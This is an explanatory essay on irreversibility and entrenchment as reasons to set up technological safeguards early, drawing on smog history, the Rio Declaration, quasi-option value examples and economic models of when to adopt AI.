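# Irreversibility and Entrenchment as Reasons to Set Up Technological Safeguards Early

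## What is the argument, and what does it mean by irreversible?

Societies mostly handle new technology by trial and error. People use it, find out what goes wrong, and then fix it or make rules for it. Advocates of early safeguards argue that this approach fails for some technologies, because some of the damage is permanent and because a technology that millions of people rely on is hard to change. In those cases, they argue, some safeguards have to be in place before there is firm evidence of harm. A safeguard here is any rule, design feature, test or institution meant to prevent, limit or reverse harm from a technology. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before there is firm evidence that it will occur. The argument developed mainly around environmental questions, and writers on AI policy have since adopted it.

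The car is a good example of the usual order of events. Americans had 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and 26 million in 1943, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997). In the summer of 1943 Los Angeles had its first recognised episodes of smog. People could see for only three blocks, their eyes and lungs burned, and they blamed a nearby chemical plant. The smog continued after the plant shut down, and it continued after the county set up an air pollution authority in 1947 to regulate power plants and oil refineries. The cause was not known until the early 1950s, when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out that sunlight was acting on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from car exhaust. This account of the smog comes from the *History* published by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator.

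Cleaning up the air took decades more. California adopted the country's first tailpipe standards in 1966, when Americans had 78 million registered cars, three times as many as in the year of the first smog. Catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, came into use in 1975, and a year later the state limited lead in gasoline so the converters would work properly. By 1995 the average vehicle in California emitted 58% less nitrogen oxide and 80% less hydrocarbon than in 1970, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the technology would have developed more slowly if the state had not pushed carmakers to meet tough standards.

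So late repair by trial and error more or less worked, partly because smog clears soon after emissions fall. It also helped that cars wear out, since a rule for new cars then eventually covers most of the fleet. But late repair did nothing for people the smog had already hurt. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that nobody can recover the lives that air pollution takes, and that some kinds of pollution change the body for decades.

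### The argument step by step

1. Some harms from technology are irreversible: nobody can undo them, or only at a cost or over a time that makes undoing them no real option.
2. A technology in wide use is hard to change or withdraw, because people, firms and other systems have come to depend on it. This state is entrenchment.
3. Firm evidence of harm often arrives only after the irreversible harm has happened or the technology has become entrenched.
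4. Some safeguards are much cheaper before that point than after it, and some are possible only before it.
5. So society should put some safeguards in place before there is firm evidence of harm.

The fifth step does not quite follow from the first four, because all four could be true of a technology whose worst harm is minor or far-fetched, and it would be silly to put much effort into guarding against that. The argument also needs a premise about value, namely that the possible harm, weighted by its likelihood, outweighs the downsides of acting early, including those of guarding against something that never comes. Two people who agree on steps 1 to 4 can still disagree on step 5 because they differ on how likely the harm is or how large those downsides are.

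The conclusion is also only that some safeguards should be set up early, and a safeguard can be much less restrictive than a ban. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, distinguish four kinds of precautionary measure: abstinence (not doing the risky thing), prevention (making the harm less likely), mitigation (making it smaller) and amelioration (fixing the damage afterwards). Amelioration comes after the harm, but people can set up the means of repair in advance, and under this argument that may be among the most useful things to do early.

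The argument depends heavily on step 3, an empirical claim that is true of some technologies and false of others. If a ladder collapses the first time its buyer climbs it, the danger is obvious right away. With asbestos, the evidence came later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of a danger that people disregarded because scientific proof was lacking. By the time researchers had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

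Steps 2 and 3 together form what scholars of technology call the control dilemma, after David Collingridge. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, explains that a new technology is easy to govern before anyone knows what governance it needs, but is entrenched by the time they know. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI regulation and goes a little further, arguing that by the time harms become visible, path dependence (the way early and sometimes accidental choices narrow later ones) and institutional inertia may have made real correction impossible. Entrenchment does not always prevent correction, since California corrected cars when they were already deeply entrenched.

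### Irreversibility and entrenchment are separate reasons

Steps 1 and 2 often turn up together, but either can occur without the other. If a modified organism escapes from a single trial plot and spreads through the wild, the harm may be permanent, even though no industry depends on the organism and no voter would miss it. By contrast, a whole economy depended on cars, but most of the harm their exhaust did to the air could be repaired.

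The difference between permanent harm and entrenchment affects how useful late evidence is. Once the organism has spread, even perfect evidence can't help that ecosystem, though it might save the next one. Late evidence about an entrenched technology is still useful, but acting on it is harder. The safeguards differ too. To guard against permanent harm, one wants to prevent the event or at least keep the first exposure small. Safeguards against entrenchment should keep the technology easy to withdraw, and might include an expiry date on a licence, a second supplier, or a legal power of recall. California's regulator, CARB, records that it first used such a power over cars in 1996, when it made General Motors fix more than 11,000 pickups and SUVs already on the road.

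Lawyers have sometimes used the word "irreversibility" for both worries. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they commit themselves to it. In a 1989 case under that law, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had to consider when a court should halt a project whose study was missing or inadequate. Part of his answer was that officials are less willing to tear down something nearly finished than something barely begun, so a late study will change little. Sunstein discusses this under the heading of irreversibility, but it is a rather pure form of entrenchment, because workers can still dig up a half-built road and the only obstacle is the officials' reluctance.

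Entrenchment can also turn into irreversibility. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people hand a skill over to AI and lose it through disuse. The model assumes that relearning is multiplicative, meaning that people regain a skill more slowly the less of it they have left, so recovery almost stops when skill nears zero. Under this assumption, a society that delegates for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The result is mathematical, with no data from any real society, and it depends on the assumption about relearning. People do learn skills from nothing when teachers or manuals survive. Still, the mechanism is clear enough to take seriously. Dependence at first makes switching back difficult, and if the alternative decays in the meantime, switching back may become impossible.

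### What "irreversible" means

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. If the government delays an oil project for five years, the oil it would have produced in those years is not produced then. Nobody can reverse an act that is described narrowly enough, as exactly this thing done at exactly this time. But with unlimited time, energy and money, people could perhaps undo almost anything, and then nothing would be irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, require any useful definition to avoid both results.

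The word "irreversible" is ambiguous partly because different fields use it differently. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, irreversibility is neutral and nearly universal. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, note that complete reversibility is an axiom of Newtonian mechanics that no real process attains. Economists mean a sunk cost, such as money spent on advertising, which can't be recovered. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means that the organ will not recover, and the term implies that this is bad. The argument for early safeguards needs a sense close to the doctor's, but it also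 needs the economist's concern with the cost of reversal.

According to Sunstein, people who worry about irreversible harm mean one of two things. The first is loss of flexibility. If a government cuts down a forest and later learns that the forest was worth more standing, it cannot act on what it has learned. If it had waited, it could still have chosen to keep the forest or cut it down. Decision-makers who expect to know more later should therefore be willing to give something up to keep the choice open. Economists call the extra value of keeping it open quasi-option value. In this sense, an irreversible step is bad because it is both permanent and taken in ignorance, so someone who already knew the forest was worthless would lose nothing by cutting it down.

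The other meaning is the loss of something unique that nothing can replace. When a species of tiger dies out, people may regret losing an animal that could have proved useful, but they also think that something of its own kind has gone, which no sum of money or other animal can replace. They would think so even with perfect information, so this meaning is separate from the value of keeping options open. Sunstein adds that a thing without substitutes need not be infinitely valuable. People make trade-offs about such things all the time, as when they take some precautions for their children and decline others. He thinks that flexibility fits climate change best and uniqueness fits the extinction of species. Loss of flexibility also provides a rough rule, which is to pay a premium for precaution, whereas uniqueness is only a reason to think about the loss in the right way. A later paper, *Irreversibility*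 (Sunstein 2010), applies both meanings to public health, with the overuse of antibiotics among its examples.

In *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) adds that the living may owe it to future generations to avoid some irreversible losses, but grants that a theory of such duties is hard to spell out.

An irreversible change is not necessarily bad. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but usually does little harm, and Pols and Romijn count education as an irreversible change that is usually good. In Sunstein's account, permanence makes a serious harm worse but does not make a trivial one serious. Precautions can also have irreversible effects. Money spent on cleaner power stations is a sunk cost, and a country that gives up coal may end up with nuclear waste instead. Critics have built on this to argue that precaution is paralysing, since it seems to forbid every option. The permanence of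 a harm is a reason for care, but it has to be weighed against other reasons, some of which also concern permanence.

### Degrees of reversibility

Irreversibility lies on a continuum between the afternoon of tennis and the extinct tiger. On Sunstein's view, the practical question is usually what it would cost to reverse a change, rather than whether it can be reversed. How long reversal takes and how much of the earlier state it restores matter as much as cost. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows that a loss can be irreparable even when a remedy exists, if the remedy is inadequate.

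Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 996 papers on human-caused environmental change and found 91 that made real use of reversibility or irreversibility as a concept. About three quarters of those gave no definition. Buhr and colleagues distinguish a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on some stated timescale, from a categorical one, in which no return is possible at all, as with extinction. In the relative sense, whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the timescale chosen. Two influential studies of climate tipping points set a "political" horizon of under a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that takes 600 years to grow back is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

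Even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has changed its definition of "irreversible". In the glossary of its fifth assessment, a disturbed state was irreversible if natural recovery took much longer than the disturbance had taken. In the sixth, recovery has to take much longer than the timescale of interest. A spill that poisons a lake in a day, and from which the lake takes ten years to recover, seems clearly irreversible under the older definition, but under the newer one it is irreversible only if the timescale of interest is much shorter than ten years. Both definitions count only natural recovery, which is the wrong test for technology because people want to know whether they themselves can undo the harm a product causes.

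A further difficulty, which bears directly on step 3, is that some systems recover only if they are pushed back much further than they were first pushed, a pattern known as hysteresis. Such a system can look just like one that will spring back. In a 2021 paper that Buhr and colleagues quote, Rosier and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge of the system, one generally cannot tell whether it has crossed a tipping point except by reversing the pressure and watching what happens. So the evidence that can arrive too late includes evidence about reversibility itself. People may believe they are still in the trial-and-error stage and learn otherwise when they try to correct the error.

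Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to the party affected. They propose that a change is irreversible for a party if three conditions hold: its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer; the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them; and the change either destroys something that the party has reason to think nothing can substitute for, or creates something without a functional equivalent. When Tanzania's government leases farmland to a foreign investor for 99 years, the change may be reversible for the country but irreversible for the smallholders who farmed there. The death of a language is irreversible for everyone. The definition also distinguishes substitutes from compensation. Bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water, but it is not a substitute because it will not quench their thirst.

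The weak spot in the definition is the clause about creation. Pols and Romijn include it to cover things such as nuclear waste, but the problem with nuclear waste is that it lasts a long time and can't be undone, rather than that it lacks a functional equivalent. The definition is still a useful check on loose talk, because anyone who uses it to call a harm irreversible has to name the people who are stuck with that harm.

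### Four cases

Felling an ancient forest is irreversible in some respects and reversible in others. Tree cover returns over decades if people replant and protect it, and Pols and Romijn class large-scale deforestation as only locally irreversible, because a coordinated international effort could address it even where a village could not. But the forest's age cannot be restored within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Sunstein quotes two economists who say that destroying the Korup forest in Cameroon, which is some 60 million years old, would have "an awesome finality". Such a loss is irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses, since whoever fells the forest gives up a choice and destroys something unique.

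Undoing the buildup of a persistent pollutant is mainly a matter of time and cost. Smog clears when emissions fall, but some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and because they accumulate, even falling emissions add to the stock. The main loss is flexibility, since each year's emissions narrow what later governments can achieve at a bearable cost. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might one day shorten the wait, but Buhr and colleagues warn that robust evidence is lacking that this could reverse changes to the global climate. The pollutant may also cause a different kind of harm by destroying something unique, such as a species.

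Publishing a secret takes a moment and little effort, but afterward nobody can make readers forget it or be sure of finding every copy. The loss of secrecy is as categorical as extinction. How much harm it does depends on whether the owner can change the fact that was revealed. Replacing a leaked password removes most of the harm, but a patient can't replace a leaked medical history, and a government that has released a workable weapon design can't change the physics. This harm can happen without any entrenchment, and without a period of gradual damage during which evidence could build up, so safeguards for secrets like the weapon design have to be in place before the first release.

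Human extinction is the extreme case on every scale. It would be complete and permanent, and nobody would be left to repair it. It does not even fit Pols and Romijn's definition neatly, because the party for whom the change is irreversible would no longer exist. Extinction differs from the other three cases in that nobody could learn from it, so trial and error would not work. After a forest is felled, the climate warms or a design leaks, people can still learn from what happened and protect the next forest.

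### The wording of the Rio Declaration

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known official statement linking irreversibility to precaution. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

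The principle fairly clearly permits a government to act against a grave environmental threat while the science is still unsettled, and an opponent cannot defeat the measure simply by pointing out that the proof is incomplete. It is less clear whether the principle requires anything. It opens by directing states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely and according to their capabilities, but does not specify what that involves. The operative sentence then rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. As Turner and Hartzell observe, someone who takes no precautions at all still complies fully if they give a different reason, such as expense, or no reason. The statement from the Wingspread Conference, a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and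 places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The Rio text also leaves its main terms undefined. It sets no threshold for how serious damage must be, how long it must last to count as irreversible, or how plausible a threat must be. Because the text covers "serious or irreversible" damage, a literal reading includes damage that is permanent but trivial, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. The requirement that measures be cost-effective presumably excludes most such cases. But judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how much harm it will prevent, and the principle is meant for situations in which people don't know that.

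Principle 15 covers only part of the five-step argument. It addresses irreversible harm and evidence that arrives late, but not entrenchment, so it does not obviously apply to a technology whose damage is moderate and reparable but which will be very hard to change in twenty years. It is also limited to the environment. Pols and Romijn see no good reason for that limit, since social institutions can suffer irreversible damage too.

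## How much is it worth to keep options open while we learn?

The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective precautions, but a government can't judge whether a delay is cost-effective without a way to value the chance to decide later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Two papers showed that this method can go wrong when one of the choices is permanent and better information is on the way. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

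The averages mislead because they treat the decision as a one-time choice, although a planner who waits can decide again later. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, draws the choice as a decision tree. The benefits of developing a piece of land are known, but preserving it may turn out to be worth more or less than that. If the planner will never learn which, preserving the land permanently is worth the average of the high and low values. If the planner will learn before the second period, they can keep the land if its value is high and develop it if its value is low. This is worth more, and the difference is the quasi-option value. Developing at once is worth the same with or without the information, because it leaves nothing to decide later. The prospect of information can therefore change this choice from development to preservation, but not the reverse.

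### A worked example

Suppose a planner can deploy a technology now or wait one period, and deployment can't be reversed. Deploying now yields 10 in the first period. In the second period, the technology yields 100 if it is safe (probability 0.8) and loses 300 if it is harmful (probability 0.2).

- Deploy now: 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30
- Wait and learn nothing: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 20
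- Wait and learn the truth: 0.8 × 100 = 80

If a study will reveal by the second period whether the technology is harmful, a planner who waits can drop a harmful technology and lose nothing. This raises the value of waiting from 20 to 80, so the quasi-option value is 60, all of it from the one case in five in which the planner avoids losing 300. A planner who compares only the first two lines will deploy, because waiting then seems only to forfeit the first period's 10.

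The planner should pay at most 50 for the study, not 60. Without the study, the best choice is to deploy, which is worth 30, and with it the best choice is worth 80. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise distinguishes this kind of option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

Real tests miss some harmful technologies. If a test catches a harmful technology with probability q and never flags a safe one, waiting is worth 20 + 60q. This is better than deploying now if q exceeds 1/6, so even a test that misses four out of five harmful technologies would justify the delay. This threshold is low because the first period's income is small compared with the avoidable loss. If deployment earned 40 in the first period instead of 10, the test would have to catch more than two thirds of harmful technologies to justify waiting.

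False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If a test catches half of the harmful technologies but wrongly rejects a quarter of the safe ones, waiting is worth 30, the same as deploying at once. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits of a safe technology that was kept off the market.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the planner learns the truth by the end of the first period and can then withdraw the technology without loss. Deploying now is worth 10 + 80 = 90, compared with 80 for waiting. Information is as valuable as before, but the planner can now use it without waiting, and so gains the extra 10 by deploying now.

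Most real withdrawals lie somewhere between free and impossible. If withdrawal costs c, deploying now is worth 90 − 0.2c, and waiting is better once c exceeds 50, a sixth of the harm that withdrawal would prevent. Entrenchment can therefore justify a delay even when the technology could still be removed.

The planner may also not know whether withdrawal will be possible. If there is a probability r that deployment will prove permanent, and withdrawal is otherwise free, deploying now is worth 90 − 60r, and waiting is better once r exceeds 1/6. Mäler derives a more general version, in which the best amount of early development falls as the probability of irreversibility rises. This matters for systems with hysteresis, which people may not recognise as irreversible until they try to reverse them. Enough doubt about whether such a system can be reversed can justify some restraint before anyone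 establishes that it has passed the point of no return.

The case for waiting depends most on the assumption that the planner learns while waiting. A moratorium has no quasi-option value if nobody can learn anything during it. If the planner can learn only by deploying, waiting is worth 20 again and deploying now is worth 30, so the planner should deploy, even though the harm is as large, as likely and as permanent as before.

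### When learning calls for more caution, and when for less

The example has only two choices. When a planner can choose how much to deploy, the prospect of learning does not always favour restraint. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published the standard condition for when it does, and Mäler explains the reasoning behind it.

A little more development today changes the best result the planner can achieve tomorrow, and how much it does so depends on the planner's beliefs tomorrow. Better information spreads those beliefs out. Instead of still thinking that harm has a 20% chance, the planner will be close to certain one way or the other. If the change plotted against the beliefs is a concave curve, which bends downwards, spreading the beliefs out lowers its average, and the planner should develop less today. If the curve bends upwards, the planner should develop more. If it does some of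 each, its shape alone doesn't determine whether the planner should develop more or less.

In the worked example, the curve stays at zero while the chance of harm is below a quarter, because the planner would deploy in the second period anyway. Above a quarter it falls in a straight line to −300 at certain harm, so the curve bends downwards. Its value is zero at the starting belief of 20%, but its average over the two beliefs that a perfect study can produce is −60. This difference of 60 is the quasi-option value again, here as the loss from having deployed too soon.

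Mäler shows that more learning calls for less irreversible development in a fairly broad class of cases, those where the benefits in the two periods add together and each further unit of development brings less benefit than the one before. The effect may also extend to some problems in which the benefits of one period depend on what happened in another, since Epstein's condition applies to them too, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*.

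It can fail when deployment can be reversed at a cost. Suppose the technology in the example is as likely to be harmful as safe, and withdrawing it costs 15. A planner who will learn nothing should stay out, because the best plan after deploying is to collect 10 and then pay 15 to withdraw, a net loss of 5. But if the planner will learn after the first period whether the technology is safe, deploying now is worth 10 + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 15) = 52.5, while waiting is worth 50. The expected information is a reason to deploy sooner in this case, because it gives the planner an even chance of finding that the technology is worth keeping, rather than the certainty of having to pay to withdraw it.

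Mäler finds that when each unit of development costs the same amount to reverse, the prospect of learning more can either increase or decrease early development. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagreed about global warming, with some arguing that the prospect of better climate science called for deeper cuts in emissions now and others arguing the opposite.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect also fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they strongly prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later. If such people expect information to make the future better, they will want to enjoy part of the gain today. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a similar condition in 2000 for consumption that may cause harm later. If we leave irreversibility aside and assume a common type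 of utility function, the prospect of learning reduces consumption today only if people's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of their dislike of risk, is below one.

The 1974 result still holds for permanent, all-or-nothing choices despite these exceptions. But they mean that "we will know more later" is not by itself an argument for precaution. Anyone who uses it also has to explain how the new knowledge would change what people do.

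### Safeguards can be irreversible too

Money spent on a safeguard often can't be recovered. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that most business investments are sunk costs that a firm could have delayed while it waited for more information. The OECD likewise notes that both the costs of a public policy and the benefits at stake may be irreversible. A regulator who expects to learn more can therefore keep options open either by acting early to protect those benefits or by leaving the safeguard budget unspent. The value of keeping the budget unspent counts against acting early.

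Suppose a technology is already in use and, as before, has a 0.2 chance of causing a loss of 300. A safeguard that would prevent the loss costs 40 and has no other use. Building it now avoids an expected loss of 60, for a net gain of 20. But if the planner will learn whether the loss is coming before it occurs, and can still add the safeguard then for 40, waiting is better. Four times out of five the planner will never have to buy the safeguard, and the expected net gain is 0.2 × (300 − 40) = 52.

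Building early is as good as waiting only if the safeguard gets more expensive. In this example, the later price would have to reach 200, five times the early price, for the two plans to be equal. More generally, if we will learn in time whether the safeguard is needed, its price has to rise by a factor of one over the probability that it will be needed. A safeguard with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being needed has to be a hundred times cheaper now than later, unless waiting would leave it too late. The argument that safeguards are "much cheaper" before a technology becomes entrenched therefore depends on how many times cheaper they are, and the less likely the harm, the larger that ratio has to be.

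Climate economists studied both kinds of irreversibility in the 1990s. Charles Kolstad modelled a government that can neither recover what it spends on pollution control nor remove greenhouse gases already emitted. Alistair and David Ulph focused on the irreversibility of emissions. A government that learns climate change is worse than expected can usually respond by cutting its later emissions. In models of this kind, being unable to undo past emissions constrains the government only if it would then want emissions below zero. When that is unlikely, the prospect of learning more adds little to the case for cutting emissions today, and the unrecoverable cost of pollution-control equipment is a reason to cut more slowly.

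That conclusion concerns only the value of waiting for information, so the expected damage from emissions can still justify deep cuts now. The conclusion also applies better to gradual damage than to a tipping point, because a government that has passed a tipping point may very much want to emit less than zero.

### Sunstein's principle as the price of an option

Sunstein turns the economics into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which society should pay a premium to freeze the status quo and keep its flexibility while it acquires new information. This is much like buying a financial option, where an investor pays a small sum today for the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. In the worked example, the premium is the 10 that the planner gives up by not deploying in the first period.

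Sunstein's principle is a sound corrective to simple averaging, but it does not settle how large the premium should be. That depends on the likelihood of harm and the quality of the coming information, which are what people disagree about in debates over precaution. If the chance of harm in the example is p, waiting for a perfect study is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1/30. Two experts who put the chance at 1% and 10% can both accept the principle, yet the first would advise the planner not to wait and the second would advise waiting.

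A delay meant to keep an option open also needs a time limit. The planner gives up 10 for one period because an answer will arrive at the end of it. If the answer is repeatedly postponed, the planner loses another 10 each period, and after a few periods the total loss may exceed the value of the option. A freeze is easier to justify if the government also funds the research and sets a date for reviewing the decision.

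Keeping the status quo may not preserve flexibility. If a technology is already spreading, leaving it alone lets it become entrenched, while stopping it may make past investments unrecoverable. The status quo can also do permanent harm, as when patients die of a disease that a delayed drug would have cured. A planner then has to compare irreversible losses on both sides. The principle of keeping options open also covers only the loss of flexibility, not the loss of something unique.

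### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have recently applied this reasoning to AI, with conflicting results. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. Society learns just from the passage of time, as each year without a disaster makes it more confident that none is coming.

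A planner who is neutral about risk should adopt the technology in a given sector when

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability of being unable to switch back. The square bracket is the present value of the losses from being stuck, including the lost output of the old technology and the continuing damage, δ, from the new one. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology wherever it was better, as in the worked example with free withdrawal.

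Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and typically speeding up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

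Surprisingly, a better technology spreads more slowly, partly because faster growth in its capabilities also means faster growth in the damage it can do. Also, when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of it. With the illustration's numbers, though, the formula has the first sectors adopting the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of about 18 for the slower-growing one. The faster-growing technology then spreads more slowly because the remaining sectors are the ones where being stuck with it would be worst.

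The long delays depend on very large damages. In the main version of the model, a disaster makes the new technology do at least as much harm as good in every sector that uses it. When Acemoglu and Lensman solve the model for smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are a poor guide to actual timetables.

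Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. A single rate for the whole economy slows adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. A "regulatory sandbox", as Acemoglu and Lensman call it, can change the order by letting sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and making the others wait until a set date. In the model, some version of this policy always improves on leaving firms alone.

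*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that society can discover AI's harms only by using it. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

When adoption is reversible, learning by doing gives even a moderate pessimist a reason to adopt. Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 3, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 40% should not adopt, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. With learning by doing, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 60% chance of a benefit worth 0.9 in the second, which adds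 0.54. The plan is worth 0.34 overall, so the planner should adopt everywhere at once and withdraw if the harm appears.

Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers find evidence of harm without anyone adopting the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt on present evidence.

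| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, if learning could change the later decision |
| In the lab, or with time | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

In both models, an optimistic planner who faces a permanent choice should slow down. The models differ when harms can be discovered only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman justify their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that early use might also teach society something or add to the risk. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are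 hard to assess without real market use.

Each side is right about some harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but not how the market for junior lawyers will change once every firm has the same software. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and many physical products, but sees more difficulty where AI interacts with human behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once it is widely used.

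Gans's assumption about the speed of learning is harder to accept, because it implies that a trial covering 5% of the economy has only a 5% chance of revealing a harm. Clinical trials involve a tiny fraction of the eventual patients and still detect many side effects. In one version of the worked example, deployment is permanent and harms can be discovered only through use, but the planner can start with part of the market. If the chance of detecting harm equals the share covered, as Gans assumes, the best plan starts with about 58% of the market and is worth about 40. If a trial in 5% of the market would catch half of all harmful technologies, that trial is worth 49. Both plans are better than deploying everywhere, which is worth 30, and waiting, which is worth 20.

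In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI will probably have consequences that are difficult to reverse, and proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them. This is close to the sandbox that Acemoglu and Lensman favour, but the two policies would not always start in the same sectors. A sandbox starts where the least can go wrong, whereas an experiment meant to reveal harm may have to take place where harm is likely, and the planner then has to keep it small enough to stop.

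## Why are safeguards harder to add once a technology is in wide use?

An experiment is easy to stop while few people depend on it. The control dilemma concerns what happens after that point. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote of a technology's harms that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

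Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. According to the legal scholar Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, his chief cases were nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, along with a longer history of the car. In this book and another from 1992, Collingridge also examined prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects take years to complete, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure. Someone who orders a large reactor may wait a decade to find out that the design was a mistake, and by then several more may be under construction. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Building in large units can make output cheaper if the decision was sound, but it raises the control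 cost if it wasn't.

Entrenchment can also hide the evidence that would favour an alternative. In Collingridge's example, electricity planners who feared shortages assumed that demand would grow quickly and built big central power stations. Consumers used more electricity because it was plentiful, so the forecasts looked right and the planners built more of the same. Collingridge called this a hedging circle. Planners caught in it don't find out how much electricity people would have used if the money had gone into insulation or smaller plants.

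His own remedy was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, and Parson finds that risk management since then has gone better than the starkest version of the dilemma would predict. Several mechanisms make correction harder once a technology is in wide use, and some of them weaken with time while others get stronger.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

The simplest reason is sunk capital, which is money already spent on equipment that can't be recovered. Suppose a dirty power station costs 3 to build and 5 to run for each unit of electricity, and a clean one costs 4 to build and 3 to run. Before either is built, the clean station is cheaper, at 7 against 8. Once the dirty one is built, the 3 is already spent, so the owner compares 5 for running it with 7 for replacing it, and keeps it. A government that wants the clean station would now have to charge the dirty one more than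 2 per unit, when before construction it would have had to charge nothing. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of the problem because it ends when the equipment wears out. That takes perhaps fifteen years for cars, but a dam can last a century.

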